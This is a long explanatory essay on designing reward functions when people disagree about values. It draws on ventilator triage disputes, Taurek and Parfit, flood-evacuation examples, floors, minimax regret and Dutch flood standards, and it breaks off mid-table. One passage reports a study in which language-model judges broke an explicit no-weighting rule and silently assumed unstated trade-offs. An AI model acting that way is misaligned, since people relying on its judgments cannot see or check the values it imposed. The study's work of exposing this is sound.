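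It is easy to mistake an objection to a trade-off for a very high weight. Suppose a councillor says that the town may not flood the hamlet, however many homes that would save. An analyst might record this by making one home in the hamlet worth 1,000 in the centre. The software would then open the sluice as soon as doing so saved more than 12,000 homes, which is exactly what the councillor ruled out. The analyst can check by asking how many homes would be enough. If the councillor names a number, a weight can represent the view. If the answer is that no number would do, it can't. (Some people give that answer because they dislike the question, so it's worth asking again about lives instead of homes.)

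### The ventilator plans of 2020

In early 2020, US hospitals feared running out of ventilators for Covid-19 patients. Several states had plans for deciding who would get one. Such a plan is much like a reward function, because it ranks patients by a rule that somebody chose in advance.

Alabama's 2010 plan included people with severe intellectual disabilities or advanced dementia among those who "may be poor candidates for ventilator support" (Human Rights Watch, 2020). On 24 March 2020, the Alabama Disabilities Advocacy Program filed a complaint with the Office for Civil Rights at the US Department of Health and Human Services. One of the groups behind the complaint read the plan more strongly than that wording, as an order to hospitals to withhold ventilators (Center for Public Representation, *Alabama Withdraws Discriminatory Ventilator Rationing Policy*, 2020).

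Pennsylvania gave patients a priority score. HHS's *OCR Resolves Civil Rights Complaint Against Pennsylvania* (2020) summarises a complaint alleging that the score used existing conditions that are disabilities and didn't require doctors to assess each patient individually.

Suppose a scoring rule gives each patient 1 to 4 points for organ failure, adds 2 points for anyone with a listed disability, and gives ventilators to the patients with the lowest totals first. A disabled patient with 2 points for organ failure has a total of 4, so she loses the ventilator to a patient with 3 points and no disability, even if her doctors think she is more likely to survive.

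Part of this objection is factual. If her condition does reduce her chance of survival, a doctor can take that into account for her individually, and the 2 extra points aren't needed. But better predictions would not answer all the objections from the disability groups and the civil-rights office. The office's director, Roger Severino, also rejected giving disabled people lower priority because someone assumes their quality of life is lower. This objection is to having any penalty, so a designer who treated it as a dispute about weights and offered to reduce the penalty from 2 points to 1 would not resolve it.

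On 28 March, the federal office issued guidance that hospitals could not give disabled or older people the lowest priority for care, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *HHS-OCR Complaint of Alabama Disabilities Advocacy Program*. It resolved the Alabama case on 8 April. According to HHS's *OCR Reaches Early Case Resolution With Alabama* (2020), the office was concerned that hospitals could deny or stop ventilation simply because a patient had an intellectual disability, or refuse it to everyone above a certain age. Alabama agreed to remove the 2010 criteria from its websites, to announce that they were not in effect, and to keep similar disability provisions and fixed age limits out of future plans. The office closed the case without a formal finding that Alabama had broken the law. Pennsylvania revised its guidelines the same month. Tennessee revised its plan in June, which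 led to the office's fourth resolution with a state, according to HHS's *OCR Resolves Complaint with Tennessee After it Revises its Triage Plans* (2020).

These settlements removed some criteria but did not choose between the rest. Alabama had already published a newer plan in February 2020 without the disputed wording, but that plan did not make clear how hospitals should allocate ventilators in an emergency, according to Alabama Political Reporter's *Feds resolve complaint over "discriminatory" Alabama emergency ventilator policy* (2020). A hospital could obey the law and still have to decide whether to give a ventilator to the patient most likely to survive, to the one who arrived first, or by lottery.

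### An argument that no reward function is neutral

The ventilator disputes ended because a federal office could enforce the law. Where the law permits several reward functions, someone still has to choose one, and there is a general argument that no choice will be neutral:

1. An optimiser needs a ranking of every pair of outcomes.
2. Informed, reasonable people rank some of those pairs differently.
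3. No way of combining their rankings is neutral between them.
4. Therefore, any reward function that planners install imposes a view that some people reasonably reject.

The first three steps are all open to challenge.

### Whether software needs a complete ranking

An ordinary optimiser gives every plan a number, so for any two plans, either one ranks higher or they tie. Software can also work with a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs unranked. The flood town could adopt the rule that one plan ranks above another only when all three groups rank it higher. This would eliminate the earlier 11-hour plan, which is worse than Phased on every attribute, but keep the four original plans, because the groups disagree about every pair of them.

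So the first premise is false as stated, since software that only recommends plans can stop at a shortlist. But software that dispatches buses has to end up with one plan, and if the ranking doesn't select one, a random draw or a default must. Unlike a ranking, a random draw doesn't imply that the chosen plan is better, but it still determines who gets the bus, and people can reasonably object to leaving that to chance. The argument therefore needs only the weaker premise that software acting alone must choose a plan even when the ranking doesn't select one.

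The philosopher Ruth Chang has suggested that a machine facing such a choice should stop and wait for a person. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) questions whether machines need to recognise these choices at all, since people have long relied on ordinary algorithms that don't recognise them. Stopping also has a drawback in a flood, because the manager may have only a few minutes to answer.

It would also be hard to make software stop at the right point, and Pareto-efficiency isn't a good test for this. In Kim and colleagues' relief model, the plan that ignored evacuation time was far slower than the next one but left only 34 fewer people without supplies. Neither plan is better on both counts, yet few people would struggle to choose between them.

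### Options that are neither better, worse nor equal

Some choices are hard for one person even without a disagreement. Suppose the manager has thought carefully about Fast and Corridor and can't say that either is better. An analyst might conclude that she finds them equally good. Then somebody finds another bus, and an improved version of Fast moves 210 residents who need help instead of 200. If u is the score of a plan,

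u(Fast) = u(Corridor) and u(improved Fast) > u(Fast)

together imply that

u(improved Fast) > u(Corridor)

If the original plans were equal, ten more residents should be enough to decide between them. But she may well still be unable to choose, because ten residents seem minor compared with eight hours of evacuation time and ten hours of road access. In that case the original plans weren't equal, and no single number for each plan can represent her view.

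The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two options *incommensurable* when neither is better and they are not equally good. It reserves *incomparable* for options with no positive value relation between them, but notes that usage varies. Philosophers have usually assumed that if two options are comparable, the first must be better than, worse than, or as good as the second. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang argues for a fourth relation, being *on a par*, which holds when options are comparable overall but so different in kind that none of the other three applies.

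A more ordinary possibility is that one plan is better by the manager's own values and she hasn't worked out which. This would also explain her hesitation over the improved plan, since someone who is very unsure which of two plans is better will often stay unsure after a small change. The analyst can ask more questions to see whether her uncertainty shrinks. If it doesn't, parity becomes more plausible but isn't proven.

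In the software, a range of weights can represent either possibility. Fast beats Corridor only if evacuation time has a weight above one third, so if the manager accepts any weight from 0.25 to 0.40, neither plan wins throughout the range. Moving ten more residents doesn't change this, because at a weight of 0.25 Fast is 12.5 points behind and the extra residents can add at most 3.75. The software should therefore leave the two plans unranked, but the range doesn't show whether further reflection would help.

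### Whether one side is simply wrong

The second premise is that reasonable, informed people disagree. A utilitarian, who thinks the right choice is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, could reply that people who reject the best plan have made a moral mistake. On this view, planners have no more reason to redesign a reward function because of that mistake than to redesign a bridge because someone made an arithmetic mistake.

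People disagree about whether small losses to many people can outweigh a grave loss to a few, even when all the facts are fixed, so this question is a good test of this reply. Suppose three residents are stuck in a flooded street late in the evacuation, and each has a 50% chance of dying unless a rescue crew gets through. To let the crew through, the managers would have to close a lane, which would delay 12,000 people by ten minutes each but not endanger them. The managers must choose between 2,000 person-hours of delay and an average of 1.5 deaths.

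If the reward function treats a death as equal to 1,000 person-hours, the expected deaths count for 1,500 person-hours and the software keeps the lane open. At 10,000 person-hours per death, it sends the crew, but it would keep the lane open if the closure delayed more than 90,000 people. For any finite rate, there is some number of delayed people above which the town leaves three people in mortal danger to spare the others a ten-minute wait.

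Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, denies that losses to different people add up in this way. No one has a migraine just because many people have minor headaches. He would compare what each trapped resident stands to lose with what any one driver stands to lose, and the driver loses ten minutes however many other drivers are waiting. Taurek allows that some differences are so large that even the person with less at stake should prefer to bear the loss, and ten minutes against a serious risk of death is presumably one of them. But he doesn't claim that we must always spare the person with the most to lose.

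Many people will agree with Taurek so far, but most will reject the conclusion he draws from the same reasoning. He imagines having enough of a drug to save either David, who needs all of it, or five others, who need a fifth each. Taurek sees no duty to save the five. If all six were strangers, he would flip a coin to give each an equal chance, and he would do the same if there were fifty others instead of five.

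In one of his arguments, Taurek supposes that the drug belongs to David. David does nothing wrong by taking it himself. If someone tells him that five deaths would be worse than one, he can fairly ask "Worse for whom?", since his own death is worse for him. If David may choose the outcome that is best for him, Taurek sees no reason why someone else who owned the drug could not choose it too.

A year later, Derek Parfit replied in *Innumerate Ethics* (1978) that David may refuse to give up his own life, but a person who loses nothing either way doesn't have that excuse. Parfit also finds nothing mysterious about adding up suffering. On his view, fifty headaches involve more suffering than one, and about the same amount whether one person has all fifty or fifty people have one each.

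Another explanation for cases like the closed lane, from Parfit, is that we may want to help the three residents because they would otherwise be the worst off, not because losses can't be added. To separate the two ideas, he asks whether we should save one person with arthritis from going blind rather than save any number of blind people from getting arthritis. The single person faces the greater loss, but without help they would all end up equally badly off, with both conditions. Anyone who would help the blind people if there were enough of them is giving priority to the worst off and can still believe that five deaths are worse than one. But unless that priority is absolute, enough ten-minute delays would still outweigh the danger to the three.

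There are also positions in between. *Why the numbers should sometimes count* (1988) argues that numbers are always relevant but only sometimes decisive.

Parfit thought that equal concern for everyone favours the larger group: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, argues that this doesn't follow. Majority voting and a rule that gives everyone a veto both treat people equally, because under either one it makes no difference who holds which view. Taurek's position resembles the veto rule. If one person joins one side of a tie, that person breaks the tie under majority voting but not under the veto rule. The philosopher Frances Kamm objects that ignoring the extra person means not counting her. Muñoz answers that equality alone doesn't require giving each person the power to break ties.

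A rescue boat illustrates another of Kamm's arguments. The boat can reach either Al in the north or both Bob and Cait in the south.

1. Saving Bob and Cait is better than saving only Bob, because it is better for Cait and no worse for anyone else.
2. Saving only Bob is exactly as good as saving only Al.
3. Therefore, saving Bob and Cait is better than saving only Al.

According to Muñoz, Taurek can reject the second step by claiming that the two rescues are on a par. Adding Cait then need not settle the choice, just as adding ten residents didn't settle the manager's choice between Fast and Corridor. Muñoz finds Taurek's view extreme and allows that some objections to it might succeed, but he suspects that no argument from premises both sides accept will settle whether numbers count.

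None of this is a good reason for a rescue service to flip coins. Taurek sets aside special obligations, such as an army doctor's duty to soldiers, and a public service could have such an obligation to the residents who fund it. Those residents might all agree in advance that the boat should save as many people as it can, since nobody knows who will be alone in the north. The debate is better evidence for the second premise. After almost 50 years, philosophers who accept the same facts still disagree, and it would be odd to dismiss everyone on one side as uninformed.

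Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, gives two answers to a utilitarian who insists that one side is right. First, probably no existing moral theory contains the whole truth, because each has implications that are very hard to accept. Second, even someone who had found the truth couldn't expect to convince everybody else by evidence and reasoning. The second answer draws on the political philosopher John Rawls, who called this lasting disagreement between reasonable people the fact of *reasonable pluralism*.

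This is enough for the second premise, which doesn't require the dissenters to be right. But it doesn't show that imposing a view is always wrong. For example, most people think a town should impose speed limits even on drivers who disagree with them.

### Looking for a rule that everyone could accept

The third premise is that no way of combining people's rankings is neutral. Arrow's theorem supports this for voting rules, and the flood town's scores depended on choices of scale that no group's preferences could determine. Two other approaches are meant to avoid these problems by using moral theories or principles instead of people's scores.

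One is to treat moral disagreement as uncertainty. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord propose that people should consider how likely each moral theory is to be true and, where the theories are comparable, choose the option with the best average result across them. Suppose a planner is 90% confident in a theory that adds up delays and deaths at 1,000 person-hours per death. On that theory, keeping the lane open is better by 500 person-hours. The planner gives the other 10% to a theory on which it is gravely wrong to abandon people for the sake of a short delay. If that wrong is as bad as x person-hours, the planner should send the crew when

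0.1 × x > 0.9 × 500

which means whenever x is more than 4,500.

The method helps a planner who has doubts take a minority view seriously without being sure of it. But neither theory gives a value for x. The second theory doesn't measure wrongs in person-hours, so the planner has to choose a conversion rate, much as an analyst does when comparing the groups' points. For theories with no common scale, MacAskill and his co-authors suggest adjusting the scores so that they have the same variance under each theory. That is a reasonable convention, but a supporter of either theory could object to it. The 90% is also just one planner's level of confidence, and Gabriel points out that people who use this kind of method would still have to justify their conclusions to others with different, equally reasonable levels of confidence.

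The other approach is to look for principles that people with different moral outlooks can each accept for their own reasons. Rawls called this kind of agreement an *overlapping consensus*. In the ventilator disputes, a doctor could support individual assessment because it predicts survival better, a disability group because it respects equal worth, and a state lawyer because it avoids a lawsuit.

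Gabriel considers human rights the most promising source of such principles worldwide, but he recognises that the most widely accepted rights mainly forbid things. They can forbid excluding disabled patients, but they don't determine who should get the last ventilator. Rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. Agreement on a word can also hide disagreement about what it requires. All three of the flood town's shelters might want a "fair" delivery plan, but one might mean equal shares and another might mean giving the most to whoever has least.

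Gabriel also discusses Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, behind which people choose principles without knowing their own position or moral beliefs. He suggests, tentatively, that they would oppose large gaps between winners and losers and might give priority to the worst off. But Harsanyi's chooser, who has an equal chance of being anybody, would want the highest average. In the flood town, the two versions lead to opposite results. Phased is the best of the four plans for the worst-off group and has the lowest average. (Rawls meant his principle for the basic institutions of a society, so he might not have applied it to one evacuation.)

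Shared principles can rule out some reward functions, but they rarely leave only one. A fair procedure for choosing among the rest can help people accept a result they dislike, as voters accept losing an election, but it doesn't make the result neutral between their values.

With these corrections, the argument supports a weaker conclusion than its fourth step. If the town lets software choose among Fast, Assisted-first, Corridor and Phased, the reward function will favour values that at least one group can reasonably reject. Some reward functions are still worse than others by every group's values, such as one that selected the 11-hour plan.

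### Choices made while designing the system

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* that designers settle contested questions throughout a system's development, not only at the end, and often without noticing. They distinguish *normative uncertainty*, where the system lacks information about what people want, from *normative indeterminacy*, where no agreed standard exists yet. For example, a system can look up how many hours of road access a hospital would trade for an hour of evacuation time if the hospital has stated the figure. It can't look up whether a resident who refuses to board a bus counts as a failure of the plan if nobody has decided that.

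Dobbe and colleagues argue that three common responses each address only part of the problem. Researchers who see the problem as missing knowledge try to learn people's preferences from their behaviour, which doesn't work well when behaviour is hard to observe. Critics who believe that no scheme can capture everyone's values often reject the system, but rejection alone doesn't produce a better one. Others define measurable standards of fairness, which may not match what people outside the field mean by fairness.

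In their view, MacAskill's approach to moral uncertainty belongs with the first response because it assumes that any option must be better than, worse than or equally as good as another. One can give some credence to the view that two options are on a par, but that view provides no number to put into the average.

Several of the decisions they describe have clear equivalents in the flood town. When designers choose which information the system will use, they may leave out people who need help in their own houses, and then no choice of weights in the reward function can protect those people. A system that meets its specification in a simulator may still fail when drivers ignore their assigned routes. Once the system is in use, people need a way to leave it or change it. Residents on a flood plain can't opt out of the town's traffic plan the way customers can leave an online service, so it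 is more important that their objections reach someone who can act on them.

Dobbe and colleagues treat dissent as useful information about a design because it shows where the supposed consensus is false. They want designers to provide channels for dissent at every stage and, if it persists, to keep open the option of not building the system. They present their framework as a conceptual guide and don't specify how much dissent should stop a project.

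They also extend Chang's idea of parity from one person to a group of stakeholders, which blurs the useful distinction between one person finding a choice hard and several people disagreeing. The flood town's three groups disagree even though each has a complete ranking of the four plans and none finds the choice hard. A manager who regards two plans as on a par can decide for herself which to support, but one group can't settle what the other two want by reflecting further.

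Choosing not to build a system also has limits in an emergency. A city that rejects a facial-recognition system can do without it, but if the flood town rejects its planning software, a dispatcher still has to decide whether to send the last bus to the care home or to somebody else.

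## Choosing a plan when no reward function is agreed

The town needs a plan before the water arrives, even if its groups still reject each other's reward functions. It can rely on the disputed judgments as little as possible by working in this order:

1. Discard every plan that is not Pareto-efficient.
2. Discard any plan that scores lower than one particular rival under every set of weights the groups regard as reasonable.
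3. Discard any plan that falls below a *floor*, a minimum level on an attribute that every group accepts.
4. If several plans are left, apply a rule that the town announced beforehand.

### What the groups already agree on

The first step keeps all four original plans, but this depends on how the town treats random choices between plans. Osika and colleagues point out that the usual set of efficient solutions can be wrong if planners can choose between solutions at random and the analysis ignores this. If the town judged a random choice by its average results, an equal draw between Fast, Assisted-first and Corridor would beat Phased on every attribute, like the earlier gamble on the bridges, and Phased would drop out. For a single flood, the town should keep Phased for now and consider a lottery in the fourth step.

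The second step uses *admissible weights*, the sets of weights that the groups accept as reasonable. The flood town could start by admitting each group's own weights and every compromise between them. When one plan scores higher than another under all of these weights, decision analysts call this a *necessary preference*. With additive scores, the analyst only has to check the three groups' own weights, because the result for any compromise lies between theirs. Since the groups disagree about every pair of the four plans, this step doesn't remove any plans yet.

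The groups can make progress by narrowing the range of weights. If they all came to accept that residents who need help deserve more than a third of the weight, Assisted-first would beat Fast under every remaining set of weights, which would eliminate Fast. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* that narrowing the range can decide more pairs but can't reverse a pair already decided under the wider range. The groups can therefore settle one point at a time without reopening earlier results.

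This step still depends on the formula. If the groups agree that every attribute deserves a weight above 0.3, each of the other three plans beats Phased under all the allowed weights, so the analyst can discard Phased but still can't rank the other three. But Phased came first with equal weights and square roots. If some groups want a curved score, the analyst should check that a plan also loses under that formula before discarding it.

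### Evaluators that supply the missing weights

Software that compares plans may pick a winner even when the comparison should be left undecided. Pan and colleagues tested this with language models acting as judges. The models compared two answers to a simple task on five pass-or-fail criteria, such as correctness and brevity. They could pick a winner only if it was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. If each answer was better on some criterion, they had to report the comparison as undecided. The instructions explicitly banned weights and majority voting. In the main test, the researchers supplied the result on each criterion, so the models only had to apply the rule.

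Six fairly small models, running without a reasoning mode, correctly handled every pair that had no conflict. But they picked a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts, depending on the model. When the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, the models picked the same answer again in 577 of these cases, and it was always the one that won on more criteria. In a separate test, three models with reasoning switched on broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments.

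Better reasoning doesn't help if nobody has provided a rule. Pan and colleagues gave a more capable model, GPT-6.1-sol, the text of 200 conflicting pairs in both orders, with no instructions about trade-offs. It picked a winner in 176 of 400 cases, and in 119 of those it did not state the trade-off it had assumed. Pan and colleagues call this *silent value completion*. The same model never picked a winner in a conflict when given the explicit rule, but the required output format also changed, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

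Counting criteria would fail as a neutral default in the flood town. It produces the same cycle as the groups' votes, with Fast better than Assisted-first on two of the three attributes, Assisted-first better than Corridor on two, and Corridor better than Fast on two. Counting also ignores the size of each difference. Corridor's advantage of only 10 people over Phased on residents counts as much as Phased's 3.6-hour advantage in speed. An assistant should therefore recommend a plan only if it states the exchange rate it used.

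Stating the assumptions doesn't make them right. Pan and colleagues also analysed 30,425 comparisons in which people judged AI responses on four criteria and named an overall winner. In 78% of the comparisons, one response was at least as good on every criterion and better on one. Where people named a winner in these comparisons, they picked the other response 0.9% of the time. Limiting the criteria's weights to between 0.2 and 0.4 decided another 756 comparisons, but with an error rate of 3.9%.

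The errors were more common when the researchers inferred the admissible weights from a few of each person's earlier choices. For 2 of 80 people, no weights fitted those choices. The person had named a winner in 106 of the newly decided comparisons, and the result contradicted that person in 16 of them. Before the town drops a plan in the second step, it should therefore show the groups that plan next to the one that beats it and ask whether they agree.

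Who scores the plans on each criterion also matters. When Pan and colleagues replaced a person's own scores with the average of three other people's, disagreement with that person's overall choice rose from 0.6% to 28.8%, even though the rule stayed the same. Counts, such as the number of residents moved, are less prone to this problem than ratings, such as "how well the plan protects residents".

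### A separate policy for each set of values

Software can also keep different views separate and train a policy for each, as Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) do in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. Each person compares pairs of simulated runs, once by overall preference and once for each value, such as safety. From the comparisons on single values, the system learns one shared reward for each value. From the overall preferences, it groups people into clusters and learns how each cluster weights the values, then trains a policy for those weights. During training, people also compare new runs from the current policies, so that the system learns more about the behaviour it is likely to choose.

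The researchers tested the system on two artificial tasks with simulated people, running each task ten times. In the first, firefighters in a burning building had to balance professional practice against saving lives at all costs. The 15 simulated people held five different sets of weights. The system found four clusters in eight runs and five in the other two. Its rankings matched the simulated people's in 97% of comparisons on average, against about 92% for two other methods. In the second task, a car had to balance reaching its destination, safety and comfort. The 28 simulated people held 14 sets of weights, but the system found only four to six clusters. Its rankings matched theirs in 91% of comparisons, against 89% and 77% for the other methods.

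Fewer clusters are easier for officials to compare, but a minority may then share a policy with people whose values differ from its own. In the firefighting task, only 47% of the clusters' weights led to policies in the reference set of efficient policies, though the rest were generally close.

The method assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means and differ only in how much weight they give it, so it would struggle with the dispute over whether moving a resident against her will is a harm. It also uses weighted sums, and the researchers gave their simulated people only values that a weighted sum can represent. In the flood town, the system would at best return Fast, Assisted-first and Corridor, one for each group. That would help the groups see how far apart they are, but the list would omit Phased, and somebody would still have to choose a plan.

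### Floors

Groups that disagree about weights may still agree that some results are unacceptable, and they can set floors to rule those results out. In the flood town, each of three possible floors might seem modest. The table shows which plans each floor removes and which remaining plan then wins a majority vote.

| Floor | Plans removed | Winner of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| At least 250 residents who need help moved in time | Fast | Assisted-first |
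| At least 10 hours of road access to the hospital | Assisted-first | Corridor |
| At most 12 hours of evacuation time | Corridor | Fast |
| All three | Fast, Assisted-first, Corridor | Phased |

A single floor breaks the cycle by removing one plan, and the favourite plan of whichever group cares most about that attribute then wins. The care organisations don't have to persuade anyone to accept their weight of 0.6 if they can get the town to accept a floor of 250 residents. So whoever sets the floors may be choosing the plan, even if they sincerely mean the floor as a minimum and haven't looked at the consequences.

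Adding a second floor can change the result again. If the town has accepted the residents floor and then accepts the hospital's access floor too, Assisted-first drops out and Corridor beats Phased by two votes to one. The care organisations would then lose what they had gained from their own floor.

A small change in a floor can have no effect or rule out every remaining plan. Any residents floor from 201 to 290 removes only Fast. A floor of 295 also removes Phased, leaving no plan that meets the other two floors. This happens because a floor rejects a plan for falling short by even five people and gives no credit for exceeding the minimum. The town should decide in advance which floor it would relax first. Because forecasts are uncertain, it also needs to state how reliably a plan must meet each floor, for example in 95 of 100 simulated floods.

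It is best to set floors before anyone has seen the plans, and for reasons that don't depend on them. A floor of 250 is easier to defend if 250 of the residents who need help live where the water will be more than a metre deep. The analyst can then remove each floor in turn and report whether the winner changes. If it does, the groups are arguing about the choice of plan as well as about a minimum, and they should know that. (Who is entitled to set a floor is a matter of authority.)

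### Rival formulas on the Red River

Software also needs a formula for each floor, and a formula that looks cautious may not be cautious. In *Rival framings*, Quinn, Reed and colleagues (2017) studied the four largest reservoirs in Vietnam's Red River basin. Full reservoirs produce more hydropower, but holding back floods that threaten Hanoi requires empty space, and farmers need water in the dry season. The researchers expressed these aims in four ways, which they call rival framings, and found efficient operating policies for each. They then scored every policy by the measures of all the other framings.

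One framing was for an operator who wanted to avoid the worst case. A Vietnamese government committee on floods had suggested its damage penalty, which rose steeply once the water at Hanoi passed 11.25 metres. The software averaged the damage over each of 50 simulated 20-year periods and minimised the highest average.

Another framing dealt with severe floods directly by minimising how far a 100-year flood, one with a 1% chance in any year, would rise above 11.25 metres. It also set a floor of the kind the flood town might use, ruling out any policy that let that flood rise more than 2.15 metres above that level, the distance to the top of the dikes.

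The worst-case framing favoured hydropower, and several of its policies let the 100-year flood over the dikes. Quinn and colleagues attribute this to the averaging, because dry years can offset a catastrophic one. One year with damage of 100 and 19 years with none average 5, the same as 20 years with damage of 5 each. The flood scores also became much worse when the researchers tested the policies on 100 times as many simulations, and the policies' ranking changed. With the direct framing, the researchers found policies that kept the 100-year flood below the top of the dikes in both sets of simulations, but these policies produced less hydropower on average.

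The other two framings had the same limit on the 100-year flood but maximised average hydropower, and their policies' flood levels got worse in the second set of simulations. Including the floor wasn't enough by itself, so a planner should also test whether a plan still meets it in floods that the software did not train on.

Stakeholders approved the formula and supplied the alarm levels in its damage penalty, but the resulting policies did not give them the protection they wanted. In the flood town, the analyst could find the best plan under each group's preferred formula and then score it under everyone else's. Planners can use the same method when they disagree about priorities. *Adaptive (re)operations facilitate environmental flow maintenance downstream of multi-purpose reservoirs* (2024) compares a framing that puts a river's minimum environmental flow ahead of water demand with one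 that doesn't.

### The Dutch flood standards

The Netherlands combines a minimum level of protection for each person with a calculation of costs and benefits. After a flood killed 1,800 people in February 1953, a committee compared the cost of higher dikes with the damage they would prevent, but only for Central Holland, the area with the most people and wealth. This led to a standard of 1 in 10,000 a year there. The committee derived the other coastal standards by comparing potential damage with Central Holland's, without considering what the dikes would cost, according to *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands* (Kind, 2014). *The use of individual and societal risk criteria within the Dutch flood* notes that the standards also did not treat loss of life separately.

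In 2008, a second committee recommended making every standard at least ten times as strict. *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding* puts the necessary investment at 11.5 billion euros. Kind's analysis looked for the dike heights that minimise building costs plus expected flood damage, including a value for lives lost. It supported stricter standards mainly along the Rhine and the Meuse, rather than a tenfold increase everywhere, and found that many coastal standards were already relatively high.

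Minimising total cost can leave people in a thinly populated area with weak protection, because a dike for a few households may cost more than the damage it prevents. The new policy therefore also limits individual risk. By 2050 at the latest, nobody behind the dikes should face more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood, according to the Delta Programme, the national programme for flood protection and fresh water. The policy requires stronger protection where a flood could cause many deaths, great economic damage or the loss of vital infrastructure.

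In simplified form, the risk to one person is

yearly risk of death = yearly probability of a flood × probability of dying if it floods

Suppose each person in a village would have a 1% chance of dying if it flooded. The floor then requires a flood probability of at most 1 in 1,000 a year. If the cost-benefit analysis gives a standard of only 1 in 500, the floor applies instead. In a city with the same 1% chance of dying but a cost-benefit standard of 1 in 10,000, the floor makes no difference. According to Dutch Water Sector, the new standards cover more than 200 stretches of flood defences and range from 1 in 300 to 1 in 1,000,000.

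This floor is less likely than the flood town's to determine everything else. It applies to each person, so the government can't make up for weak protection elsewhere by protecting Amsterdam better, whereas the flood town could meet its floor by moving 250 residents and still leave a whole street behind. The government can also meet its floor by spending more over several decades, but the flood town has a fixed number of buses tonight, so raising the floor on one attribute may mean doing worse on another.

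The level of the Dutch floor is still a value judgment. *Derivation of new safety standards in the Netherlands* notes that the floor allows ten times the risk that industrial safety policy accepts. The justification is that flooding is a more natural hazard and exposes far more people. Someone who doesn't think a natural cause makes a death more acceptable could reasonably ask for a stricter limit.

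### The smallest maximum regret

If several plans meet the floors, or the groups can't agree on any floors, the town needs a rule for the fourth step. One option is to choose a plan that leaves no group much worse off than its favourite plan would. A group's *regret* is the score of its favourite plan minus the score of the chosen plan.

| Group | Fast | Assisted-first | Corridor | Phased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
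| Emergency managers | 0 | 5 | 40 | 20 |
| Care organisations | 40 | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| Hospital and utilities | 5 | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Maximum | 40 | 40 | 40 | 20 |

The Phased plan has the smallest maximum regret. This would still be true if the analyst considered every compromise between the groups' weights, because with additive scores a plan's regret under a compromise can't exceed its largest regret for any single group. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed the minimax regret rule in 1951 for one person who is unsure about the state of the world, and here the groups take the place of the possible states.

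Yet Phased loses to each of the other plans by two votes to one. Compared with Fast, the managers score 20 points lower under Phased and the hospital and utilities 15 lower, while the care organisations score 20 higher. Anyone who uses the rule is therefore assuming that sparing one group a large loss matters more than sparing two groups moderate ones. The two groups in the majority could reasonably object, since total regret is 60 under Phased and 45 under Fast.

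The rule also assumes that a point of regret means the same to every group. Adding 25 points to all the care organisations' scores would change nothing, because their best plan's score would rise by 25 too. But if they doubled their scores, their regret under Phased would be 40 and Phased would tie with Assisted-first and Corridor, and with any larger multiple Phased would lose.

Herman Chernoff also objected in 1954 that adding a plan nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose somebody proposes telling everyone with a car to leave at once. The evacuation would take 2 hours, move 200 residents who need help, and keep the hospital road open for 4 hours. On the town's scale, 2 hours scores 150, so the plan scores 90 for the managers, 15 for the care organisations and 45 for the hospital and utilities. Its maximum regret is 50, which is too high for it to win. But adding it raises the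 managers' regret under Phased from 20 to 45, while the maximum regret for Fast and Assisted-first stays at 40, so Phased is no longer the best plan.

An opponent of Phased could exploit this by proposing an extreme plan. One defence is to measure regret only against plans that meet the agreed floors. The floor of 250 residents excludes both the new plan and Fast, and Phased again has the smallest maximum regret, at 20. A majority vote with the same floor would choose Assisted-first, so the town needs to announce its decision rule as well as its floors.

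### Drawing lots

The town could instead draw lots among Fast, Assisted-first and Corridor. If each plan has an equal chance, each group's expected score is 50, compared with 45 under Phased, as with the gamble on the bridges. The lottery is also fair *before* the draw, in that no group has better prospects than another. Peter Diamond's argument about two care homes and one bus relies on this kind of fairness.

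The result won't look fair after the draw, because one group will score 25 and one objective will score 0. If the draw selects Fast, the residents left behind will have had a fair chance of a better plan, but that chance won't make them any safer.

Diamond's case also differs because two care homes can't share a bus if each needs all of it, so one will lose whatever the dispatcher decides. The flood town has a plan, Phased, under which no group gets only 25, so it needs a reason to risk the lottery. The lottery's extra 5 points might be enough, even if the groups are a little cautious. If each group took the square root of its overall score, the lottery would still beat Phased, 6.9 to 6.7. But if a group regards 0 on any one attribute as a disaster, the square root would have to be applied to each attribute score instead, and Phased could then come out ahead.

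A lottery's outcome also depends on which plans are entered. If somebody adds a near-copy of Fast, an equal draw between the four plans selects a version of Fast half the time, and the care organisations' expected score falls to about 44. The town can prevent this by drawing a group at random and letting it choose the plan, but the list of groups then matters more. The losing group will also have good reason to demand another draw, so officials should hold the draw in public and get the groups to accept the result beforehand. When a decision is repeated and people can recover from their losses, as with which shelter gets the first delivery each day, taking turns is simpler and guarantees everyone a share.

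Each plan in the lottery breaks one of the three floors, so if the groups accept all three floors, they have ruled out the lottery, and Phased wins without any further rule. If they considered the floors carefully and rejected all of them, the case for the lottery is stronger, because nobody regards those shortfalls as unacceptable and every group can expect a higher score.

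## Who decides, who may overrule, and how the decision is reviewed

If the town accepts all three floors, it will carry out Phased, which will move only 290 of the 400 residents who need help before it is too late. Assisted-first would move all 400, so choosing Phased leaves 110 people in danger. The town is unlikely to convince all of them that it chose correctly, but it can give them good reasons to accept that it had the authority to choose.

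### Four conditions for a fair procedure

The philosopher Norman Daniels met the same problem in health care. According to *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?*, real disputes over how to allocate it led him to believe that any theory of justice is too general to resolve them. He and James Sabin therefore developed *accountability for reasonableness*, which sets four conditions for the procedure instead of the result. The table takes these conditions from *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions* and applies them to an invented evacuation rule that sends buses first to the streets the water will reach first, and last to care homes with dry upper floors.

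| Condition | What it requires | In the flood town |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The decision rests on reasons that fair-minded people agree are relevant | The time until the water arrives counts. The value of a house doesn't. |
| Publicity | Anyone can find out the decision and the reasons for it | The town publishes the order of the streets, and its reasons, before the flood season. |
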